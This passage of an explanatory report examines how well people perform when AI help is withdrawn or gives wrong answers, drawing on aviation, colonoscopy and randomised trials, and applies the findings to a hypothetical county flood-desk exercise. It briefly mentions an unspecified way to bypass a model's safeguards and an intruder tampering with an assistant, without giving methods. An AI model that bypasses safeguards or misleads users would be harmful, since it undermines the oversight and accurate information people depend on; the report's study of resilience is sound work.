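The last part of the study comes closest to testing untrustworthy AI. The researchers secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument faults, then fed the pilots false readings. In the first two cases, other cockpit instruments still gave correct readings. In the third, every airspeed reading was wrong.

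| False reading | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Followed the false reading into trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| Airspeed | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

Nearly every pilot noticed each fault, yet 12 of them kept following the faulty altimeter. All five who did not look at another altimeter ended up at the wrong altitude. In the airspeed failure, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at most twice, but the others set it off between 4 and 13 times. An exercise that scored only whether pilots noticed the fault would have given almost all of them full marks.

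Pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. If so, a county that trains its officers every year on the same blank screen may be preparing them for few other failures.

About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. In the navigation test, the pilots' minds wandered 20 per cent of the time with the flight computer on and 5 per cent with it off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots keep their thinking skills if they follow along while the automation works, and lose them if they don't. That is plausible, but some people may be both less attentive and worse at navigating. The loss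 of skill is also an inference, because nobody had tested these 16 pilots before they moved to automated aircraft. The inference rests on the pilots' reports that they had once trained thoroughly with radio beacons and now never practised with them.

### Practice in the past month

How often to switch the AI off depends partly on how quickly skills fade. For the doctoral thesis *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline. Each flew a simulator approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. The cloud was lower than reported, so the pilots had to abandon the landing and climb away on one engine.

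An airline examiner rated 78 per cent of the pilots as flying to the standard the airline wanted, and the other 22 per cent as safe but noticeably weaker. A second examiner independently rated 16 of the flights and agreed almost completely. The pilots' results depended much more on how much they had flown by hand recently than on how many hours they had spent in less automated aircraft over their careers. Recent practice particularly affected how well they held their airspeed, and poor airspeed control has contributed to many accidents. On average the pilots had flown three approaches by hand in the previous month, and some had flown none.

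The result probably overstates pilots' usual skill without automation. Every pilot had just passed the annual licence check in the same simulator, so they were warmed up and the weakest had perhaps already been screened out. A county that ran its exercise in the week after a refresher course would get a similarly inflated result.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, reached a similar conclusion with 126 randomly selected airline pilots. Recent practice was a better predictor of how precisely a pilot flew a manual approach than total flying hours or time since flight school. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, did worse than short-haul pilots. Both studies compared different pilots at one moment and did not vary how much they practised, so some pilots may fly by hand more because they are already good at it. Still, the studies suggest that years of experience are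 a poor guarantee of current skill. The flood desk's most senior officer, who sorted reports by hand for a decade and then stopped, may not be its best backup.

These results also matter for scheduling planned outages. A county that followed the rule Google uses for its lock service might switch the assistant off for four hours each quarter. If practice in the last few weeks matters most, an hour or two every month would probably keep the officers' skills sharper, but such short sessions could not show how they cope through a whole night.

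Ebbatson's thesis also suggests that accuracy alone is an incomplete measure of skill. In a separate study of pilots in training, their accuracy in following the flight path hardly changed over the course, but the size of their control movements fell by 60 to 80 per cent. They had learned to get the same result with less effort. A team that has lost practice could do the opposite, meeting its target during an exercise by working much harder. Observers at the flood desk could record how often officers reopen a report, look up a procedure or skip a break, because those signs may appear before the number of reports drops.

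### What regulators ask of pilots

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, has acted on this concern mostly through advice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that in 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to include manual flying in normal operations and training, because continuous use of automation does not reinforce the skill. It also reports that three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process for making sure pilots stayed proficient and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew by hand.

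In its current circular, *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA holds each pilot responsible for being "fully capable" of flying the aircraft manually and asks airlines to identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights. It also asks pilots to stay aware of where the aircraft is and where it should be, the skill that Casner and colleagues found weakest. The circular does not have the force of law.

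The binding rules mainly set minimum levels of activity. A US airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Casner's 16 pilots all flew regularly and had presumably met that requirement, but 15 made navigation errors. Nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to stay active, and one who falls short must do 40 hours under supervision before returning. They must also practise specified emergencies and pass an operating test every year. A crisis centre could most usefully copy the annual test, because a record of hours spent sorting by hand does not show how well anyone sorted.

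### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The study closest to a withdrawal of AI tools comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Endoscopists' work is usually measured by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

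Four Polish clinics introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, with an average of almost 28 years' experience. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) when working without it afterwards. If the two groups of patients were alike, about six more in every hundred had adenomas that the doctors missed but would have found before.

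The fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent is weaker evidence than the clinics' place in a randomised trial suggests. After the AI arrived, it was switched on or off automatically according to the date, so chance decided which patients had it. Comparing AI days with other days is therefore a reasonable test of what the software adds. But the fall compares one season with the next, and no doctors were chosen at random to go without AI altogether. All 19 started using it at about the same time, so anything else that changed between September 2021 and March 2022 could have caused the fall.

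In a randomised test of deskilling, researchers would give the AI to half of a group of doctors. After a few months, they would have all the doctors work without it for a while and compare the two halves. An organisation about to introduce an AI assistant could do this cheaply by giving it to some offices six months before the others and testing everyone without it just before the second group starts.

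### Objections to the colonoscopy study

Critics first suggested that differences between the patients might explain the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59, down from 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas. But 45 per cent of them were men, up from 38 per cent, and men have more adenomas. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the fall remained about as large. They could not adjust for everything, and for more than a third of patients they did not know why the doctor had ordered the examination.

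A more worrying change was Poland's suspension of its national bowel cancer screening programme for all of 2022. The clinics filled the free appointments from their waiting lists, and their diagnostic colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded, and the doctors may have worked to a different timetable. Budzyń and colleagues list this as a possible distortion.

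The researchers also had no data on withdrawal time, the time the endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back out. Doctors who rush find less, so without those times nobody can tell whether the doctors had become worse at seeing adenomas or had spent less time looking. An exercise planner would address rushing through staffing or supervision, and lost skill through practice.

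The sample of doctors was small, and although most of the endoscopists found fewer adenomas than before, four improved. The highest clinic rate before AI, 39.7 per cent, fell by 12 points, while the two lowest fell much less. An unusually good autumn would tend to be followed by a more ordinary winter even if nobody had introduced AI.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find the other outcomes hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. The lack of significance is weaker evidence against deskilling than it looks. The average fell by about a fifth, much like the main result, but results varied so widely between patients that a study of this size could easily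 miss a real decline. The unchanged number of advanced adenomas is harder to dismiss. If the doctors did miss more growths, they probably missed mainly the less dangerous ones, though this is uncertain because the whole study included only about 90 advanced adenomas.

A comment published alongside the study called it the "first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling, according to Healthcare in Europe (2025). The study may still be almost the only evidence of this kind. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling. The review lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients among the possible explanations for the study's result.

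In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted its result but objected to the alarm. They argued that doctors with a reliable tool shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure the camera sees the whole bowel, and that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital does not preserve the skills it would need without the tool. They recommended that hospitals schedule periods of work with the AI off and audit performance with and without it separately.

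Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is real. They also maintained that trials comparing colonoscopy with and without AI could overstate the software's benefit if the participating doctors had already come to rely on it, because that reliance would lower their results without it.

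### A Norwegian study that found no loss

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, they measured the share that found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres. This measure needs no laboratory result.

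| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. The less experienced doctors found more with the AI but did not clearly keep the gain. The experienced doctors gained nothing from it, which limits what their result can show about deskilling, because doctors who ignored the software or found little use for it had less reason to stop looking for themselves.

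The study has weaknesses. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and on average almost two years passed between their first examinations and their last phase, so natural improvement could have masked a loss. Some of them did very few examinations after the AI was removed, and one did only 14. Doctors judged polyp size by eye. The averages also hide individual differences. Among the experienced endoscopists, three did better at the end than at the start and three did worse, including one whose rate fell from 36.1 to 28.5 per cent with more than 200 examinations in each phase.

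Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right, because doctors may look less carefully while AI is part of their routine and recover once it is gone for good. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that doctors' results without AI held steady after its introduction. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, called this reassuring. But the study lasted three years, and Pedersen and colleagues caution that the doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons.

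If the loss is real but temporary, it is greatest in the first days after a withdrawal, which are the days that matter in a flood. An exercise would measure the officers at close to their worst, which is appropriate for a sudden outage but probably too pessimistic for a government order that removes a model for a month. For that case, the organisers could learn more by testing the same people again after a week without the assistant.

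Trainees may never learn a skill if AI has always done the work for them. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) call this "never-skilling" to distinguish it from deskilling.

### Testing judgement against an earlier record

The pilot study suggests that a withdrawal exercise should test more than whether staff can still carry out the manual procedure. On the flood desk, an officer may be able to read any single report and send it to the right department, just as the pilots could tune a radio beacon. Less visibly, the AI assistant also removed duplicates and grouped reports, so staff could see that nine calls from three streets were all about one broken flood wall. Without it, an officer could sort each of the nine calls correctly and send nine crews without noticing that the calls had a single cause.

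Organisers can test this without pausing the exercise. An actor playing the fire chief could ring every half hour and ask which roads are closed, where the crews are and which district is likely to need help next. The control cell knows the answers because it wrote the scenario. Evaluators can mark each reply right or wrong and plot the officers' accuracy over the night. Casner's team questioned pilots about every two minutes, but that would be too disruptive in a crisis centre, and the questions themselves could remind officers to keep track.

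When an exercise tests how a team handles untrustworthy AI, evaluators should record separately when someone says that something is wrong, when someone checks it against another source, and when the team stops acting on it. Suppose that at 21:00 the assistant starts reporting a flooded bridge as open. An officer remarks on the error at 21:05, the desk sends an ambulance towards the bridge at 21:15, and nobody calls the police to check until 21:20. If evaluators recorded only when the error was noticed, they would log a five-minute delay and miss that the desk sent an ambulance ten minutes after the officer's remark.

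After the Polish clinics introduced the AI, their endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the colonoscopies they did with its help. Their detection rate without AI can look quite different depending on whether it is compared with that figure or with their own rate before the AI was introduced. A team therefore needs its own earlier record, as well as a measure of how much of its AI-assisted performance it keeps when the tool is withdrawn.

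| Comparison | Calculation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Against the same months with AI | 22.4 ÷ 25.3 | 89% |
| Against the same doctors before AI | 22.4 ÷ 28.4 | 79% |

The first row looks reassuring partly because the doctors did no better with the AI than they had without it a few months earlier. The patients differed between the periods, so neither percentage is exact. But if a team's work with AI gets worse, its performance kept can stay high while its fallback capacity shrinks, and the decline would be visible only by comparison with the team's earlier record.

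An organisation that has not yet introduced an AI tool should therefore test its staff first, on cases with known answers, and store the results by person as well as by team. Managers should see only the totals, so that staff are not afraid to take part. The later test needs different cases of similar difficulty, so that nobody can rely on remembered answers. Many organisations already use AI tools and can no longer run this first test. They can still look in old logs for the speed and accuracy of manual work, or treat their first exercise as the baseline and track changes from there.

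With each result, the organisers should note how much of the work the person did by hand in the past month. After a few exercises, the county could compare officers who had practised for an hour with those who had practised for four, and set its own minimum. It would then have a record of how much practice people actually get, which the auditors found missing at the FAA, and a measure of how well they do.

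## Randomised trials in which AI help stops or is wrong

The Polish colonoscopy study could not settle whether AI made doctors worse, because other things changed in the same months. A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who gets the AI. In some such trials, researchers gave people an AI assistant and then took it away, and in others they left it running and planted mistakes in its answers.

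### Fractions without the assistant

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants were given 15 fraction problems. One group worked alone. The other had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-5, for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. The researchers had given the assistant the solutions in advance, so a participant who typed "answer?" got the right result at once. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

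People who had lost the assistant solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 74 per cent for people who had never had it. They also skipped almost twice as many problems. Part of this gap may come from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. The researchers kept 185 of 191 people in the AI group and 120 of 163 in the other, so the AI group probably contained more people who were bad at fractions.

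The second experiment fixed this with three easy problems that everyone solved alone at the start. It also gave the group without AI a side panel of worked examples and removed it at the same moment as the assistant, so that both groups saw their screen change. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, never had AI | Solved, lost AI | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, lost AI | Effect size for solving |
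|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% | 0.45 |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Reading | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% | 0.42 |

The effect size is the gap between the two groups divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The second experiment deserves the most weight because it was the largest and had the better design. In it, people who lost the AI solved about 8 per cent fewer problems than people who never had it, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

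These losses appeared after sessions of 10 to 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. The first minutes still matter in a crisis exercise, because that is when staff have to take over. The county in the flood example might find that its officers sort 90 reports an hour on a quiet morning when they work by hand from the start. If officers who have just lost the assistant are 8 per cent below that rate, they will sort about 83 an hour. A better test would let them use the assistant for an hour or two before the control cell blocks it, then count their output in ten-minute blocks to see whether they recover.

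The skipped problems suggest also counting the reports that officers put aside, which is probably what they will do with confusing reports they give up on. These may include the reports that most need attention. The comparison is loose, because an officer has a strong reason to carry on with a report from a flooded street, while someone who had earned about three dollars for 15 minutes of fractions had almost no reason to continue.

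### A trial that found no clear loss

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, repeated the fraction task with 704 people in the United Kingdom and got a different result. People who had practised with an assistant solved 62 per cent of the six final problems on their own, compared with 65 per cent for people who had practised without one. The difference could easily be due to chance.

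Maier and colleagues suggest that their assistant made it slightly harder to be lazy. It offered guidance by default and gave a complete answer only when explicitly asked, and fewer than 40 per cent of participants ever asked for one. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. They later solved 65 per cent of the problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked mainly for hints, who did about as well as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison is weaker than a randomised one, although the groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start.

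Another difference may matter more for exercises. Maier and colleagues told people beforehand that they would have to take the final test alone, while Liu and colleagues said only that the assistant would be available for some of the problems. People who know they will lose a tool have a reason to keep thinking while they have it. No trial has separated this explanation from the other one. An announced withdrawal already gives officers time to prepare, and if this explanation is right, they would also follow the flood more closely in the hours before the cut than they would on a normal night. The exercise would then overstate their fallback capacity for both reasons.

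Maier and colleagues also tried to protect people's skills without restricting the assistant. After each practice problem, some participants saw a short note on how much of the work they had left to the AI and what that meant for their own practice. People who saw the notes asked the AI for a complete answer on about one problem in nine, compared with one in six among those who had the AI but saw no notes. They solved about 65 per cent of the final test, compared with 60 per cent. The evidence for this improvement is modest, because it was only just statistically significant on the one-sided test that the researchers had chosen in advance. People who saw the notes scored about the same as those who had never had AI. Offering points for working without the AI reduced how often people used it but did not improve their test results.

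A county could copy the note cheaply by having the system show officers, at the end of each shift, how many of the assistant's choices they had opened and how many had gone through unread.

Evidence from outside online experiments is thinner. In a field experiment in high-school mathematics, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that students who practised with unrestricted ChatGPT did better during practice but worse in the later exam than students who had no AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided much of the loss. Maier and colleagues point out that the students with unrestricted ChatGPT did not recognise the loss. If working adults are similar, a survey that asks officers or bank executives how well they would manage without AI will overstate their ability. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar pattern among programmers who knew the language but were learning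 a new library, although Liu and colleagues list this study among those with small samples. Both trials tested people on something they were still learning, so the results apply best to the newest recruits on the flood desk.

### Doctors with planted errors

Most trials of wrong advice come from medicine, where researchers can write cases with known answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The doctors could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of them got the recommendations unchanged, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. Markers who did not know each doctor's group scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

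Doctors offered sound advice averaged 85 per cent, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where both were offered sound advice, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. The effect on doctors who read the flawed advice was probably larger still, since only about 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

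All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The course was not enough to protect them. It is unclear whether it helped, because the trial had no comparison group of untrained doctors.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results of an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

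| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, so watching them on a normal day would not have shown who would resist a bad suggestion. Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI was wrong. Ten good suggestions were enough to establish the AI's credibility, and an assistant that has sorted a county's reports well for a year will have far more credibility.

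Some professionals are misled by AI errors much less often. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung samples with and without AI in a randomised trial. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists adopted its mistake and lost accuracy as a result in only 12 of those 120 (10%). The AI made these errors itself rather than researchers planting them, and the pathologists could check its output against the sample.

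The harm from untrustworthy AI therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often people follow it when it is. Suppose the flood assistant sorts 240 reports an hour. If it is wrong as rarely as the pathology AI and officers follow one error in ten, they let through about one mistake every two hours. If an intruder makes it wrong 30 per cent of the time and officers follow half of the errors, they let through 36 an hour. The trials with planted errors made the AI wrong in 30 to 50 per cent of cases, because researchers with a few dozen participants need many errors to measure how often people follow them. Organisers also have to choose an error rate, and they should state it in the after-action report, because a team that catches most errors when a third of the answers are wrong may still miss one that comes after 50 correct answers.

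### Mistakes that people would have made anyway

A wrong decision that matches the AI's wrong advice may not be due to automation bias, because people also make the same mistakes as AI without seeing its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested how much this matters. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, the doctors saw an AI assistant's suggestions as they talked, and in the others the assistant ran in the background, out of their sight.

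When the assistant's suggestion was wrong and the doctors could see it, their first diagnosis matched it in 56 per cent of cases. When the wrong suggestion was hidden, their first diagnosis still matched it in 39 per cent. Only the 17-point difference can be attributed to the assistant, and with so few cases it was not statistically significant. An observer who saw only the consultations with visible suggestions would have attributed to the AI more than three times as many errors as it could have caused.

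The assistant also helped doctors include the right diagnosis among their top three, which they did in about 75 per cent of consultations with it and 62 per cent without it. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, and the doctors without AI could not use any reference works either, so the benefit may be smaller in normal practice.

A flood desk assistant that sends "water coming up through the road" to the roads department when a sewer has burst is making a mistake many officers would also make. If the control cell plants that error, it will learn little about whether officers check the assistant. It should plant errors that a careful officer would rarely make without the assistant, and identify them by giving the same reports to a few officers who don't have one.

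### Sixty patients and a wrong label

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would catch a faulty AI once they saw the consequences. They recruited the doctors through an online survey platform. Each doctor treated 60 invented patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

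| | Drug that works equally for everyone (105 doctors) | Drug that does nothing (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| Gave it to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave it to "barely sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated its effect on "highly sensitive" patients, out of 100 | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated its effect on "barely sensitive" patients, out of 100 | 51 | 47.2 |
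| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The doctors kept believing the labels after 60 cases that contradicted them, and the second group also believed that a useless drug worked. This may be partly because following the labels changed what they saw. In the first experiment they gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, so they saw the outcomes of only about three such patients who went without it. Neither the doctors' general attitude to AI nor their view of this system's reliability predicted how far they followed it, so picking sceptics would not have solved the problem.

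Vinas and colleagues fairly point out in the doctors' defence that they had no knowledge of the disease, that nobody told them the AI was experimental or might be wrong, and that doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have good reason not to. Officers in an emergency centre, by contrast, know the streets and can ring a caller back.

Officers who read only the reports that the assistant marks as urgent will never see an urgent one that it marked as routine. To find these errors, they need to open a random sample of the reports marked as routine. If 5 per cent of those reports are really urgent, a sample of 20 will include at least one of them about 64 per cent of the time, and a sample of 40 about 87 per cent of the time. During an exercise, observers can check whether anybody samples the routine reports without a reminder.

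### What helps people notice

Source references let people check an AI's answer, but they are not a complete safeguard. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources. The physicians judged whether the sources supported the answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

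In 48 cases a physician was right and the AI was wrong. Physicians stood by their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small. The researchers also did not randomise which answers had convincing sources, and a physician who was already inclined to agree with the AI may have read a source generously. Even so, a planted error with a convincing source is probably the harder test. The control cell could have the flood assistant report that a bridge is open and cite a genuine police message from the previous evening.

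Explanations of AI recommendations do not always protect users from errors in them. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect.

Changing the timing of the advice looks more promising. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reviews research in which wrong advice misled people less when they had asked for it. It also lists "cognitive forcing", meaning designs that make people engage with a question before they accept an answer, as a way to reduce overreliance. The physicians in the trial by Chanda and colleagues had to commit to an answer first, and over all 48 cases they kept their correct answer in about 65 per cent. At the flood desk, by contrast, the assistant sorts every report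 before an officer sees it. The county could hide the assistant's choice on every tenth report until the officer has made one. That would slow the desk a little, keep the officers in practice, and produce a running count of disagreements that would rise if somebody tampered with the assistant.

### Sound advice that people reject

A team can also fail by distrusting an assistant that is right. Chanda and colleagues measured this separately and found that when a physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician adopted the AI's answer only 64 per cent of the time.

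Experience seems to protect people from bad advice but make them more likely to reject correct advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites work by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a disease of the gullet, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16 per cent of cases.

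Planting errors in an AI's advice can lead people to reject its good advice too. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, found that wrong advice reduced people's trust in the AI and often their confidence in their own decisions. These effects were seen during the studies, and nobody seems to have followed professionals back to work to see whether they kept rejecting good advice.

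Whether a team should stop using a faulty assistant depends on how well the team does without it. Suppose officers sort 80 of every 100 reports correctly by hand, and the assistant normally gets 90 right. If a fault reduces that to 85, the officers do better to keep using it and watch it closely, even though they have caught it making mistakes. If an intruder reduces it to 70, they should switch it off. An exercise that rewards switching off at the first error would, for the milder fault, teach officers to give up an assistant that still helps them. Untrustworthy AI is therefore much harder to exercise than an outage, in which officers don't have to decide whether to use the assistant. The control cell needs to know how well the officers do alone, and it needs to include enough correct answers among the false ones to see whether officers still accept them.

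Players' own accounts are not a substitute for these counts. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mainly of nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students diagnosed cases before and after using AI. Both the 65 who improved and the 26 who got worse gave the AI higher ratings for influence than students whose accuracy did not change, so the ratings did not show whether the AI had helped or harmed accuracy.

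An honest debriefing may limit the damage to trust. After the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the researchers told participants that their adviser might have had instructions to mislead them, and showed them the correct answers next to their own. The control cell can do the same for each report within the hour, so that officers return to work knowing which errors the organisers planted and which the assistant made itself.

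### Alone, with time to think

In all of these trials, people worked alone, usually at a screen, for a few minutes to a couple of hours, and no lives depended on the outcome. The doctors in Pakistan had about 12 minutes for each case, while two flood officers who split the review of 240 of the assistant's choices an hour have 30 seconds for each.

Time pressure probably makes people follow an AI more. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), which is about ambulance services, cites studies in which people relied more on AI suggestions when they had little time to look at a problem before seeing them, and were better at judging the suggestions when they had enough time afterwards. It also reports that stress can make people reject correct solutions or decide too late. Doctors in a crisis may therefore follow bad advice and reject good advice more often than they did in the trials.

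The effect of colleagues is even less certain. A second officer may catch what the first one missed, or each may assume that the other has checked. A team also has a supervisor who can order everyone to stop using a tool, whereas participants who worked alone did not. Organisers could learn something about this by having officers use the same faulty assistant alone in the morning and in pairs in the afternoon, with different reports of similar difficulty.

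### People who will not work without AI

Trials that remove AI need people who agree to work without it, and such people are becoming harder to find. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, met this problem in its studies of experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. In the first study, in early 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. METR began a larger study in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks.

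This time more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another compared doing too much work without AI to "trying to get across the city walking". Some did not finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

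Tasks now took about 18 per cent less time with AI for programmers from the first study and 4 per cent less for new recruits, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR considers them a poor guide and believes the true benefit was probably larger, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, although its interviews suggested that higher expectations of AI were the main cause of these gaps. It expected the problem to get worse as AI improved.

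In a crisis exercise, the same bias would make fallback capacity look better than it is. Suppose a county asks its 20 officers to volunteer for a shift without the assistant. Twelve agree, and they keep 60 per cent of their usual output. The eight who decline would have kept only 30 per cent. If all 20 normally sort about the same number of reports, the county would keep 48 per cent of its output without the assistant, but the exercise would record 60 per cent because it leaves out the officers the county most needs to test.

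METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants do not choose. An employer can go further, because it can hold the exercise in working hours with whoever is on the rota. The organisers should draw the names by lot, choose the reports to be sorted, and count unfinished reports as failures. People can still avoid the day by taking leave or swapping shifts. If three of the eight officers on the list do so after hearing what the exercise involves, the after-action report should include that alongside the number of reports the other five sorted.

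## Real outages and withdrawals of AI models

Some of METR's programmers refused to work without AI, and county officers can swap shifts to avoid an exercise. A real outage takes the AI away from everyone who uses it, so it helps check what exercises predict. But usually nobody is measuring the work when an outage happens. Some of the evidence comes from researchers who found records that continued through an outage, such as code uploads or share trades, and the rest comes from what affected people told reporters or posted online.

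### The June 2026 withdrawal

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic concluded that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would start to restore access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

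The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted about two and a half weeks, but it was a mild test of fallback capacity. Stan (2026) points out in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the models had been released only three days before the order. Few customers can have come to depend on them in that time. Anthropic's other models kept working, and most customers could presumably go back to what they had used before. The same order after a year of use would have disrupted customers much more.

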